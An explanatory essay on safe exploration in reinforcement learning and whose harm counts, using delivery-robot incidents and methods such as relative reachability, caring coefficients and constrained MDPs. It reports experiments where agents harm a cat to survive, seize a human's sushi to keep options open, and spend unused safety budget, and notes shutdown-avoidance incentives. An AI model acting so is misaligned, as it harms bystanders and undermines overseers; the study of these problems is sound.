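# Whose harm counts when a learning agent explores among bystanders

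## Who can be harmed when a machine learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The method suits problems where it is easier to score a behaviour than to work out the best one in advance, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

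An agent that learns by trial and error has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes exploratory actions as ones that do not look best on present information but that teach the agent about its surroundings. Some of these actions turn out badly, and researchers call the problem of limiting the bad outcomes "safe exploration". The term does not specify whom the exploration should be safe for. The damage may fall on the machine, the company that owns it, a customer or a bystander. Engineers, courts and ethics boards have all had to decide how much harm to bystanders counts, and they have reached different answers.

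### A delivery robot on a crowded pavement

Wheeled robots now carry meals along busy pavements. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) describes their move from small pilots into commercial food and parcel delivery. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Alignment*, describe trips of a couple of miles, sometimes with a single camera for vision, past parked scooters, abandoned furniture, building works and unpredictable pedestrians.

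The robot can practise much of this in simulation, or copy it from people. To copy people, He and colleagues began with 300 hours of driving by 281 robots that human operators steered remotely. Neither simulation nor copying covers everything, though. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* that walking habits and social norms vary too much from place to place for a simulator to capture, so a robot should keep learning where it works.

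Suppose a food delivery robot learns by trial and error how close it can pass before people flinch, whether walkers in its city tend to step left or right, when to edge into a gap and when to wait for a bigger one, and how fast it can take a kerb. While learning, it may take a kerb too fast, tip over and break. It may hang back behind a crowd and deliver the food cold. Or it may edge into a gap that closes and knock someone down.

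The robot here is the agent. The owner is the company that deploys it and gains from what it learns, and the user is the customer who ordered the meal. A bystander is a person the robot may harm who does not own, operate or use it. Harm to the robot itself is called own damage, and in practice it is a loss to the owner, who pays for repairs.

| Mistake | Owner | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
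| The robot tips off a kerb and breaks | Pays for the repair; learns which kerbs to avoid | Gets no meal | Usually loses nothing |
| The robot waits too long and arrives late | Refunds the order; learns when waiting is needless | Gets a cold meal | Loses nothing, and has more room |
| The robot knocks someone over | May face a claim; learns which gaps are too small | May get the meal late | Suffers the injury |

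The owner learns something from every mistake. Bystanders may benefit later from a more careful robot, but the person who fell benefits no more than anyone else on the street. The user's position depends on the machine. Someone riding in a self-driving wheelchair, for example, would fall when it does.

A bystander has already sued over an injury of this kind. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in 2023 when a Starship Technologies robot crossed in front of her. Her lawsuit alleges that the robot reversed as she walked behind it, knocking her down and fracturing her spine.

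When a company learns from its robot's mistakes, the people hurt may be bystanders who never touched the robot. In Tallinn in October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked hard to avoid it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship's head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him: "There are many lessons to be learned, but exceptional situations do occur."

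Smaller harms are easier to overlook. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) covers a morning when several robots from the company Coco rerouted at once and crowded a sidewalk. Nobody reported an injury, but pedestrians lost the use of the space. None of these reports ties the incident to exploration, but they show who can be affected by a robot's mistakes, whatever the cause.

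### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the robot's task as a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- S, the set of states, where a state s describes the situation at one moment.
- A, the set of actions a that the agent can take.
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before.
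- r, the reward that the agent receives at each step.
- γ (gamma), a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation. The return is the sum of discounted rewards over a whole run, and because chance plays a part, what matters in training is the average, or expected, return of a policy:

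J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Learning is the search for a policy that makes J(π) as large as possible.

The robot of Nagahisa and colleagues fits this description closely. Its state contains the direction and distance of the goal, the robot's own velocity, and each pedestrian's position and relative velocity, with two numbers for each. A child, a runner and a 73-year-old woman are all represented by the same four variables. Each action is a velocity. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for hitting a pedestrian. If the gap d between robot and pedestrian falls below 0.2 metres without contact, the reward is (d − 0.2) × 0.125, a penalty of at most 0.025 per step. Otherwise the reward is zero.

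### Whether a harm is recorded, what it weighs, and who agreed to it

People who ask whether such a robot takes bystanders into account often conflate three questions: whether any number in training changes when a bystander gets hurt, how large that change is compared with everything else the agent gains or loses, and whether the bystander accepted the risk.

The reward just described records harm to pedestrians better than one might expect, since it has a term for hitting them but none for the robot tipping over. It also has no term for passengers who fall inside a braking bus. Some designers record harms in a separate cost function with its own limit, but a harm omitted from that function has no effect on training either.

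A simulation by Siebinga and Abbink (2025), in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, shows how a robot's reward can leave out a burden on bystanders. They trained two robots to meet a simulated pedestrian on a pavement 2.5 metres wide. Both were rewarded for making progress and reaching the far end, and heavily penalised for collisions and for leaving the pavement. The second robot also received a small penalty for the collision risk that the simulated pedestrian perceived. In 200 test meetings each, neither robot hit the pedestrian or left the pavement, so a log of collisions would show no difference between them. Yet the pedestrian sometimes had to dodge the first robot, whose reward did not account for this, but hardly had to steer or sidestep around the second. Siebinga and Abbink have not yet validated their pedestrian model on real people, so the size of the effect on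 a street is unknown, but a reward can leave out such a burden whatever its size.

Weight is a matter of arithmetic, and the results can be surprising. Suppose that a robot with the reward above is close to its goal and can either push past a pedestrian or wait ten seconds. In their second paper of the year, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, use the same penalties with steps of a quarter of a second, and a collision ends the run. Ten seconds is then 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, the value that Siebinga and Abbink chose for their robots, waiting shrinks the reward for arrival from 1 to 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. If pushing past carries a probability p of hitting the pedestrian, its expected return, leaving aside the small penalties for near misses, is

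(1 − p) × 1 − p × 0.25 = 1 − 1.25p

This is larger than 0.67 whenever p is below about 0.26. With these figures, the best policy is to save ten seconds even at a one-in-four chance of hitting a person.

The example is artificial. It borrows its discount factor from another team's robot, and the robots that Nagahisa and colleagues trained collide far less often than this, presumably because going round people seldom costs ten seconds. But nobody has to write such an exchange rate down for it to govern what the robot does. It follows from the penalty and the discount factor together. The same paper has another telling figure. To teach the robot local custom, the researchers charged it 0.25 for failing to keep to the left of pedestrians, exactly the charge for hitting one. (The collision still costs more overall, since it ends the run and forfeits the reward for arriving.)

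The formula has no term for whether anyone agreed to the risk. The owner chose to put the robot on the pavement and the customer chose to order from it, though how much the customer consented to depends on what consent requires. Trudy Perez was at work, and the passengers in Tallinn had boarded a bus. If an engineer raised the penalty for hitting a pedestrian to a thousand, the pedestrian would still not have agreed to anything. A paid tester who walks in front of the robot has agreed to some risk, but if the reward has no collision term, training will not count a collision with him.

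### Harm during learning and harm from a finished policy

The harm a robot does while learning can differ greatly from the harm it does afterward, so Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately. They score the final policy on how well it does its task and whether it stays within its safety limits, and they report the average safety cost over all of training. Without that average, an agent could hurt people throughout training and still earn a perfect safety score.

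In the April paper by Nagahisa and colleagues, a robot learned to steer around pedestrians in simulation, where its collisions hurt nobody. It began with a simple fixed rule, which on its own hit a pedestrian in 19.4 per cent of runs. After 100,000 training runs the figure was 1.2 per cent, an improvement that would benefit people who meet the trained robot. But even if the robot had performed that well from the start, its training would have included about 1,200 collisions.

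Learning can also make a robot temporarily worse. In their later paper, Nagahisa and colleagues compared several ways of further training a robot that could already navigate. Under two of the methods, the robot's success rate dropped during training, in some cases permanently. Their proposed method leaves the trained policy fixed and searches only among movements that policy already produces. With this method, the success rate barely dropped in two of the four test settings. One of their reasons for limiting exploration is to protect pedestrians. They argue that needless exploration delays the robot and may cause discomfort or danger to people around it. When they moved to a physical robot, they kept the pedestrians virtual.

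A policy can be dangerous even without exploration. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), He, Ma and colleagues tested finished policies on real pavements while a pedestrian walked across the robot's path. The best policy reached its goal in 90 per cent of trials but avoided the pedestrian in only 76 per cent. The owner and the user care most about whether the robot reaches its goal, while the pedestrian cares most about being avoided. On the longest route, 400 metres, a human operator had to step in four times.

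### Unsafe exploration and side effects

Amodei and colleagues list negative side effects and safe exploration as separate problems, distinguished by their cause. Negative side effects come from a wrong objective. The designer rewards one task and leaves out the rest of the world, so a broken vase scores the same as a whole one, and the agent does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In unsafe exploration, the objective may be entirely correct, but the agent does harm because it does not yet know the consequences of its actions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) keeps the same division eight years later.

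The textbook section *Social Impact* illustrates both side effects and harm during exploration with a delivery robot. If its owner rewards only speed, the best policy may have side effects such as spilling coffee on the carpet or running over a cat. Even if the reward is right and the best way to deliver coffee is safe, the robot may try hitting people while it explores, and only then receive the negative reward that teaches it not to.

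Practice corrects a robot's ignorance, but a robot with the wrong objective only becomes more efficient at the wrong thing. Training in a simulator keeps real people away from the early mistakes, but if the simulator uses the same faulty reward, the finished robot will still cause the side effects on the street. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes a further problem, peculiar to exploration. An agent that learns from human feedback on what it has done has to enter an unsafe state before anyone can tell it that the state is unsafe. The paper proposes generating imaginary behaviour for a person to judge before the agent acts. This method worked in a simple navigation task and a racing game.

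Bystanders come up more readily in this literature under side effects than under exploration. Amodei and colleagues' examples of exploration mostly involve damage to the agent itself or to property: an agent that destroys itself or gets stuck, a helicopter that flies into the ground, a wet mop in an electrical socket. DeepMind's examples, a robot in a ditch and an embarrassing email to one's boss, hurt the owner or the user. Ray and colleagues are the exception, and insist that a robot should never injure people while it explores. On side effects, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes bumping into humans in its list, and Amodei and colleagues call side effects a stand-in for what really matters, negative externalities. Economists use that term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, which is very nearly a definition of harm to bystanders.

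A bystander can suffer from both problems at once, and each makes the other worse. If the reward has no term for her injury, a robot that knocks her over while exploring receives no signal that anything went wrong, and may well do it again. Suppose the robot in Tallinn had been learning from a reward that penalised only contact. According to Wilkins, it touched the front of the bus, so it would have received the same single penalty whether nine passengers fell or none did. If the driver had stopped half a metre sooner and the same people had still been thrown to the floor, the robot would have received no penalty.

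## Training an agent to protect its own options or other people's

Nobody can list every harm a delivery robot might do on a busy pavement, so researchers have looked for definitions of safety that don't need such a list. Most of these definitions concern what the agent will still be able to do later, but a few concern what other people will still be able to do.

### Whether the agent can get home

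*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on ergodicity. A Markov decision process is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, which means it can recover from any mistake. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed this and favoured the states that the agent had visited least. The assumption fails for most physical machines, such as a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly and cannot recover on its own.

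Their remedy is to keep a way home open. Choose a home state s₀, such as the robot's depot, and imagine that someone recalls the robot at a random moment T. Exploration is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent reaches s₀ from wherever it is at time T) ≥ δ

The probability of return accounts for both bad luck and gaps in the agent's map. The agent must use a single return policy for every map it has not ruled out. Suppose there are two routes, and each is equally likely to be the one that leads back. A way back certainly exists, but going out is still unsafe because the agent does not know which route to take.

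Moldovan and Abbeel proved that checking this condition exactly is NP-hard, so in general it is impractical for large problems. They replaced it with a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, in two steps:

1. For every state s, find the policy most likely to bring the agent home, and a cautious estimate v(s) of its chance of success. To be cautious, the agent plans on the average of the possible maps and subtracts something wherever the maps disagree.
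2. Among exploration policies whose average v(s) at the moment of recall is at least δ, again after subtracting for uncertainty, choose the one that promises the most new information.

The agent then takes one step, updates its map and repeats both calculations.

The first tests used grid worlds where every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the squares next to it. An ordinary explorer dropped into pits and could not get out. In one map, a move east was safe with probability 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would have blocked the return. There was much more to discover in the east, but the agent stayed away with δ = 1 and went only when δ was low enough.

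They then simulated a rover on two square kilometres of Mars, using real terrain data, and measured how much uncertainty about the ground it removed in 15,000 steps. With no safety condition the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 with δ at 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Some caution helped exploration, but too much slowed it down. The 2016 paper *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* keeps the idea of ergodicity but describes the calculation as demanding even for small problems.

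The Mars result also shows why an owner would adopt such a rule without being asked, because a rover that gets stuck stops learning. The owner gets no such benefit from protecting a bystander, since a robot that has knocked someone down can go on exploring.

Suppose the delivery robot takes a corner too fast, knocks a woman down and drives back to its depot. It has satisfied the condition, although tipping off a kerb would have violated it. If a state included the woman's health, the collision would also violate the condition, because the robot could never return to the state in which she was unhurt. But in Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments a state is a place on a map, and the robot that Nagahisa and colleagues trained represents a pedestrian only by position and velocity.

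Including everything in the state creates the opposite problem. The robot could not deliver a meal, because the customer eats it and that cannot be undone. Ray and colleagues, following Pecka and Svoboda, object more generally that the condition rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. They accept the condition as a rule of thumb for some robots, but prefer constraints, which limit each kind of harm separately from the reward. The objection matters for bystanders too, because the condition counts against dropping off a kerb that the robot cannot climb again, even if that is the only way to avoid a cyclist who has fallen in front of it.

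Moldovan and Abbeel did consider harm to people in an earlier workshop paper of the same title, where they wrote that a household robot should not hurt people while it explores and that a self-driving car should not endanger its passengers. They offered three definitions of safety. One was ergodicity, and another required expected reward to stay above a minimum, as when a chemical plant experiments with its settings but must still cover its expenses. The third kept the agent within a set of states that an expert has marked as safe. Only this definition has an obvious place to specify that the robot must not hit people.

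### Charging the agent for lost abilities

Instead of forbidding irreversible actions, a designer can charge for them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

reward − β × d(x; b)

Here x is the present state, b is a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted had the agent done nothing, d measures how far x falls short of b, and β scales the penalty. An agent that has to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but it will walk round a vase rather than knock it over, since the shortcut is worth less than the penalty.

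The simplest d is 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline and 0 if it can. This makes breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability averages over every state s instead:

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. In the simplest case it is the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is then the share of possible states that the agent can no longer reach because of its own actions.

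Suppose a state records which of 100 squares the robot is on, whether the robot works, whether a pedestrian is unhurt, and whether a rubbish bin is free or permanently wedged in a corner. That makes 800 states, and at first the robot can bring about all of them. If it injures the pedestrian, it loses the 400 states in which she is unhurt, so d = 0.5. If it wedges the bin, d is also 0.5. If it breaks down and nothing else moves, it can reach only the state it is already in, so d = 799/800. The formula therefore counts the robot's own breakdown almost twice as heavily as an injury to the pedestrian, and counts that injury the same as a wedged bin. A more detailed description of injuries would change these figures, but the formula would still count states regardless of how bad they are.

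Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost abilities differently. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random, and penalises any action that changes how much the agent could earn from them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn under extra reward i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides the total by the amount attainable after doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight and subtracts that from the ordinary reward. It penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so that an agent has no incentive to avoid being switched off.

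They tested the method in five small grids. In one, a human paced across the agent's route and was removed from the grid if the agent touched them. The agent scored 1 for reaching its goal and lost 2 if it caused the side effect, but it did not observe the loss. Nobody told it what counted as a side effect, yet five random reward functions were enough to produce careful behaviour.

Random rewards can still badly undervalue harm to a person. In the 800-state example, suppose the agent is patient enough to go to the best state within reach and stay there. If each state's extra reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of 800 averages 800/801. After the person's injury, the best of the remaining 400 averages 400/401, a loss of about 0.001. After a breakdown, the agent has one state left, worth 0.5 on average, so it loses about 0.5. Its loss from a breakdown is therefore about 400 times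 its loss from the injury. This calculation does not apply to Turner and colleagues' own grid, where the human keeps moving and the agent cannot stay in any one state.

### When the agent's options stand in for other people's

Turner and colleagues defend relying on the agent's own abilities. They argue that an agent that keeps arbitrary goals within reach will often keep the right goal within reach, even if nobody knows what the right goal is. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, whoever has it. They count injuries to workers among the mistakes that a preference for open options should prevent.

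The defence is plausible for things that both the robot and people use, such as doors, floors and keys. It is weaker for a person's body, which the robot has little use for, and it fails when the robot's options compete with someone else's. A robot parked across a kerb ramp can drive off at any time, so it has lost no options, but it stops a wheelchair user from getting onto the pavement.

Competition can even lead an agent to take things from people. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in a tiny sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human. Once the human eats the sushi, the agent can no longer do anything with it. An agent with a bonus for its ability to perform possible future tasks took the dish off the belt in every run, while an agent with no safety bonus left it alone.

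The researchers fixed this by giving the bonus only for tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had done nothing. The sushi would have gone anyway, so the agent got no bonus for taking it. With this correction, the agent left the sushi alone and also avoided the damage that the researchers had set up in their other grids. The results were less reliable when a neural network estimated the bonus, which larger problems require. In the hardest grid, the agent with the estimated bonus still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent with no bonus. The correction stops the agent from taking the human's sushi, but the formula still has no term for what the human can do.

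### Rewarding the agent for other people's prospects

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds that term. In its basic setting, the agent works alone until it finishes, and then other people use the world as the agent left it. Each person has a value function V, where V(s) is the total reward that person can expect from state s onwards. The agent may lack information about who will come or what they will want, so it has a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each.

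At ordinary steps the agent receives α₁ × r₁, where r₁ is its own reward. When it finishes, in state s′, it receives

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to other people's welfare, respectively. The agent is an ordinary one that ignores other people if α₂ = 0, and it gives no weight to its own task if α₁ = 0.

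This version also rewards the agent for helping people. The others change only the sum at the end:

- **Worst case:** the lowest V(s′) on the list replaces the average, which guards against rare disasters.
- **Harm only:** the sum becomes Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state at the start. Making people worse off lowers the reward, but making them better off does not raise it.
- **Separate coefficients:** each party i has its own αᵢ, which multiplies that party's expected value.
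- **Worst-off party:** the agent receives only the smallest of those weighted values. Alamdari and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, whose name economists attach to judging a society by its worst-off member.

For example, the choice of reward changes where an agent leaves a doll that several others will want to play with next. Under the basic reward, the agent leaves the doll near most of them. Under the worst-case version, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest possible walk. Under the harm-only version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make one of the others worse off.

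Giving each agent its own coefficient can shift harm onto third parties. In another example, three agents are heading for an exit, and agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. If the first agent gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden. With a coefficient of 1, it goes round. With a coefficient of 10, it also builds a fence, at a loss of 50, to keep agent 3 out, because it counts agent 3 walking through the garden as a loss of 10 × 20 = 200. Agent 3, which had no say in the coefficient, then has to take the long way round.

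### What the coefficients did in Craft-World

Alamdari and colleagues measured these effects in Craft-World, a grid modelled on Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box. They need wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, and there is only one key. Each step carries a penalty of 1.

In the first experiment, the second agent started after the first had left. With α₂ = 0, the first agent walked out with the key, so the second could not make its box. With α₂ slightly above 0, the first agent returned the key on its way out. At higher settings, it also carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the second agent, although it lost another 12 by leaving the wood. At those settings, it lost at least as much by helping as the second agent gained.

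In the second experiment, both agents worked at the same time. The reward for this case adds each party's expected reward at every step, multiplied by that party's coefficient, so harm during the task counts immediately. This is closer to conditions on a pavement. The first agent's α₁ was 1, and it learned one of three policies:

| α₂ | First agent's policy | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
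|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, about 0.011. Letting the other agent go first lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1. Raising α₂ past 1 doesn't increase their combined reward and only moves the waiting from one agent to the other.

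The caring coefficient therefore determines how much harm to others the agent will accept for a given gain to itself. At 0.012, the first agent looks considerate because returning the key takes little effort and losing it would be disastrous for the other agent. But with the same coefficient, it would impose a loss of 80 on someone to save itself one step.

### Putting the agent in someone else's place

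All these versions need an estimate of what other people value. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, derive it from the agent's own experience. Their agent learns what situations are worth to itself, then constructs the situation in which it and another party have swapped places, and uses its own estimate for that situation as the other party's value. The agent trains towards a weighted average:

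β × (value to itself) + (1 − β) × (value to itself in the other's place)

The weight β sets how selfish the agent is and is unrelated to the β in Krakovna and colleagues' penalty. When β is 1, the agent is ordinary, and when β is 0, it acts only on its estimate of the other's interests.

In one test, a robot shared a room with a cat that wandered at random. Either could harm the other in a collision, depending on which one came from above or from the right. The robot earned a reward of 1 for every step it survived, up to 500. The more selfish robots survived longer by harming the cat, which removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

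In the other test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever took it, the second 0.9, and so on. A fully selfish robot hoarded the batteries. A setting of 0.5 gave the most equal division, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human.

The method works only to the extent that the agent and the other party are alike. Bussmann and colleagues expect physical harm to carry over from one body to another better than most rewards do. They note that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. Even physical harm carries over imperfectly, because a delivery robot can reverse into a 73-year-old woman without being damaged, so swapping places would give it no reason to avoid her.

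### Choosing the people, their values and their weights

Someone has to decide whose value functions go on the list. Raising α₂ does not protect a person who is left out, such as a passenger on a passing bus.

Counting a bystander's interests may not be enough to protect them either. In another experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, an agent had to put back a key that five others would need, but some of them could not enter every room. With α₂ = 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which only two of them could enter. With α₂ = 5, it chose a room that four could enter. It walked as far as the common area, which all five could reach, only with α₂ = 25, so the one shut out of both private rooms was the last to benefit.

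The designer also has to guess what people value. In Craft-World this was easy, because the researchers trained the other agents first and could calculate their prospects. On a street it is an unsolved problem, and people's beliefs complicate it. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) put a robot in a kitchen with a wet floor and a warning sign. If the robot took the direct route, it knocked the sign over, and the human who came in next slipped and lost 10 points. Even a robot trained to take the human into account did this when its reward assumed that the human could see everything, since someone who already knew the floor was wet would not need the sign. When the reward allowed for what the human could actually observe, the robot went around the sign, losing 2 points. Klassen and colleagues wrote out the possible human policies by hand, and they describe where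 to get such estimates as an important challenge.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that one person's rewards may be on a very different scale from another's, and that it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for this. They also warn that someone could set the coefficients so that the agent deliberately makes others worse off.

Their follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), applies the same formulas, without new experiments, to pluralistic alignment, the aim of making an AI system fit the differing values of many people. Its example is a robot cook in a student kitchen, which should leave some milk for others and keep allergens away from people who are allergic to them. The paper suggests giving larger coefficients to groups with worse prospects, or letting the members of a group vote on their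 collective value function. Either method would make the weights less arbitrary, but someone still has to define the groups, and a passer-by who belongs to none of them has no vote.

Even when the basic reward covers the right people and represents their values correctly, it lets good done to one person offset harm to another. Suppose the delivery robot can park in a spot where 50 walkers each gain 1 unit but a wheelchair user is blocked and loses 40. If all 51 value functions have equal probability, the sum rises, so the robot parks there. The harm-only version prevents this trade because the walkers' gains add nothing to the reward. But as Alamdari and colleagues note, it can still permit harm that comes with just enough good to balance it. This can happen within one person's value function, or within a single function that represents a whole crowd.

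Considering only the lowest value has a different weakness, because it can miss harm to everyone else. If someone else on the street is at −100 whatever the robot does, pushing the wheelchair user down to −40 leaves the minimum unchanged, so the robot isn't penalized. The coefficients in the worst-off rule can also have the opposite of their intended effect. The agent multiplies each party's value by a coefficient before taking the smallest, so when values are positive, a higher coefficient makes a party's value less likely to be the smallest and so less likely to count. This problem does not arise in Alamdari and colleagues' examples, where the values are negative.

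A caring reward, like any other reward, does not prevent harm while the agent is still learning. In most of Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, one action in five during training was random. Bussmann and colleagues' robot began by acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions fell to one in a hundred over a million steps. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) suggest combining methods for safe exploration with penalties for side effects. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition would restrict the agent's actions from the first step, but it protects the agent's ability to get back rather than the safety of bystanders.

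## Constrained Markov decision processes and the price they put on each harm

Penalties and caring coefficients put harm into the same sum as the reward. An agent may therefore still choose a collision penalised at −100 if it expects to gain more elsewhere, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) instead keeps harm separate from the reward and sets a limit on it.

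### Limits in place of penalties

A CMDP adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: cost functions c₁, c₂ and so on, each of which records one kind of unwanted event, and a cost limit dᵢ for each of them. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy, as before, and Cᵢ(π) for the expected total of cost i over a run. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

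For the delivery robot, one cost function could record 1 whenever the robot falls over, which the owner pays for. Another could record 1 whenever it touches a pedestrian, in which case a bystander bears the harm.

Ray and colleagues give two reasons to prefer limits to penalties. A designer can say in advance how many contacts are tolerable, but cannot say which penalty would produce that number. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also argue that safety requirements have a saturation point, beyond which further reductions no longer make a system meaningfully safer. That is plausible for the temperature of a motor but harder to accept for injuries, because four injuries are better than five.

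The approach still has a practical advantage. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method that subtracted costs from the reward at a fixed rate finished within the limit in 50 per cent of cases. A method that adjusted the rate during training, as described next, did so in 96 per cent, but it rarely earned the most reward.

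### How a limit becomes a price

Most methods of this sort use the Lagrangian, a formula that turns a problem with limits into one without them. It gives each limit a multiplier λᵢ, which cannot be negative:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ × (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ)

Take any policy and look for the multipliers that make L as low as possible. If the policy breaks limit i, the bracket is positive, and a larger λᵢ lowers L without end. If the policy keeps every limit, no bracket is positive, so the lowest value comes from setting the multipliers to zero, and L is simply J(π). The policy with the highest such minimum is therefore the best policy that keeps the limits:

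max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

Training alternates between the two halves. The agent improves its policy while the multipliers stay fixed, and then each multiplier moves by a small step η:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η × (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ))

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how λ tends to rise while the policy exceeds the limit and fall while the policy stays within it.

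While the multipliers are fixed, the limits dᵢ are constants and do not affect the agent's choice. At each step the agent in effect collects r − Σ λᵢcᵢ, the ordinary reward minus a weighted penalty for each harm. This is again a penalty on harm, but its weights are learned in training rather than chosen by the designer.

The ratio of two multipliers then sets how many more of one harm the agent will accept to avoid one of the other. If the multiplier is 2 for a fall and 6 for a contact, the agent will accept up to three more falls to avoid one contact. The derivation doesn't include how much either event hurts anyone. At the best policy, λᵢ equals the extra reward the agent could earn if limit i were one unit looser, as long as small changes in the limit produce small changes in the outcome. The multiplier for contacts is therefore high when avoiding them gets in the way of deliveries, and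 low when it doesn't. A caring coefficient at least records somebody's judgement of what another person's welfare is worth, whereas a multiplier results from the limits and the conditions on the street.

The price also depends on how strict the limit is. Tomilin and colleagues trained the same method with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

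### Harm below the limit is free

At the optimum, λᵢ × (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ) = 0 for every limit, so the multiplier λᵢ is zero whenever the policy stays below the limit dᵢ. An agent that stays below its limit on contacts just by maximizing reward therefore has no reason to avoid one more contact.

*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to run under a speed limit. Their average cost was zero after 100,000 steps and then rose. The paper says the policy "converts constraint slack into reward" and calls this the expected behaviour of a Lagrangian method when the cost is below its limit. Tomilin and colleagues describe some policies that stayed well within the limit as overly conservative, because they left part of the safety budget unused. That makes sense for a speed limit in a simulator, but if the budget counts contacts with pedestrians,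 using the rest of it means hitting more people.

Ray and colleagues do give credit for lower harm when they compare finished training runs. If two agents stay within the limit and earn the same reward, the one with less cost over training ranks higher. But the agents are not trained on this ranking.

### Safety Gym and its single cost

CMDPs are much older than modern reinforcement learning, but the benchmark that made them a standard setting for safe exploration was Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released at OpenAI in November 2019. A simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot may be a simple point, a small car or a four-legged machine called Doggo. Five kinds of element can make the floor unsafe:

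- **Hazards** are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter.
- **Vases** are fragile objects that it should not touch or move.
- **Pillars** are fixed obstacles.
- **Buttons** are a problem when the robot presses the wrong one.
- **Gremlins** are moving objects that it should not touch.

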